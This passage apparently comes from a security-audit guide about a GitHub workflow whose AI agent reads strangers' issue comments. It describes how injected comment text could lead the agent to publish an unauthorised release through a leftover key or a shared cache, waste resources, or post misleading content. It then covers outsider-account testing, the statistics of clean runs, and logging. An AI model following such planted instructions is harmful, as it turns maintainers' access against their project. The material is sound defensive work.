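When a maintainer starts the agent, it reads every comment on the issue, including those from strangers, even if the list of permitted users is correct. The maintainers could prevent this by hiding strangers' comments, but the agent is meant to work on strangers' bug reports. They therefore keep the text and assume that some of it will eventually mislead the model.

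**What the agent can reach.** The project used to publish releases from the agent's workflow, and the publishing key is still there. A stranger's comment could therefore lead to an unauthorised release, even when a trusted maintainer starts the run. The auditor rates this critical. The maintainers move the key to a separate release workflow, which only two people can start.

Removing the key isn't enough, because the agent's test runs save files in a cache that the release workflow loads, much as Cline's did. This link doesn't appear in the list of credentials, and the auditor finds it only by looking up everything the job can write to. After the maintainers stop the release workflow from using the cache, a misled agent can still propose a bad change or post a misleading comment. It can also try to spend more of the project's money, so they set a spending limit on the model key.

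**What an outsider's account shows.** The auditor makes a public copy of the repository with dummy credentials, so that GitHub treats a new account there as an outsider. Aikido, a security company, took a similar precaution when it reproduced an attack on AI workflows in a private test environment without real tokens. Simulators can miss details of the real runner, so the auditor runs the actual workflow:

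| Test | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer comments "/helper" | The agent starts | The agent starts |
| A new account comments "/helper" | Nothing runs | The action refuses, but only after earlier steps have run |
| A new account leaves a harmless request for the agent in a comment, then a maintainer starts it | The agent ignores the request | The agent ignores it in all 20 runs |

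The maintainer's test is there to show that the workflow works at all. Without it, a broken workflow would look like a successful refusal.

Testing with the new account reveals a problem that the auditor missed in the configuration. The action refuses the stranger only after the job has installed the project's software and run a set-up script. A stranger could repeat this to waste machine time. The maintainers add a condition that GitHub checks before the job starts, and keep the action's own check.

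The 20 clean runs say much less about the model than one refusal says about the gate. The gate is ordinary code, which should give the same answer each time to the same kind of account. For the model, suppose each run has probability *p* of following the request. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence, so a model that followed the request one time in eight could still have passed. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clean runs, and even those would cover only that wording and that model. This is a good reason to fix the credentials before testing the model.

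The auditor then examines the 140 runs since January. GitHub's records show who started each one, and six came from the volunteer who left in May. The two maintainers who remember those runs say the volunteer was finishing agreed work, so the runs did no harm, but nobody had noticed that the volunteer still had access.

The project's own logs record what the agent changed but not whose comments the model had received, so if the agent proposed a malicious change, the maintainers would have to guess whose text had prompted it. The logs also leave out refused attempts, which could have shown whether strangers were testing the access checks. The maintainers start saving the permanent ID of the account that started each run, the rule that admitted it, who wrote the text, every tool call and every refusal. They keep these logs outside the runner, where a misled agent can't edit them.

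According to the PCAOB, testing a control over a longer period provides more evidence than testing it briefly. The maintainers can do this without repeating the whole audit by using the logs each month to compare the accounts that started the agent with the people who should have access. They should also repeat the outsider's test whenever they update the action, because an update can change who gets in without anyone editing the workflow, as claude-code-action's January repair did.
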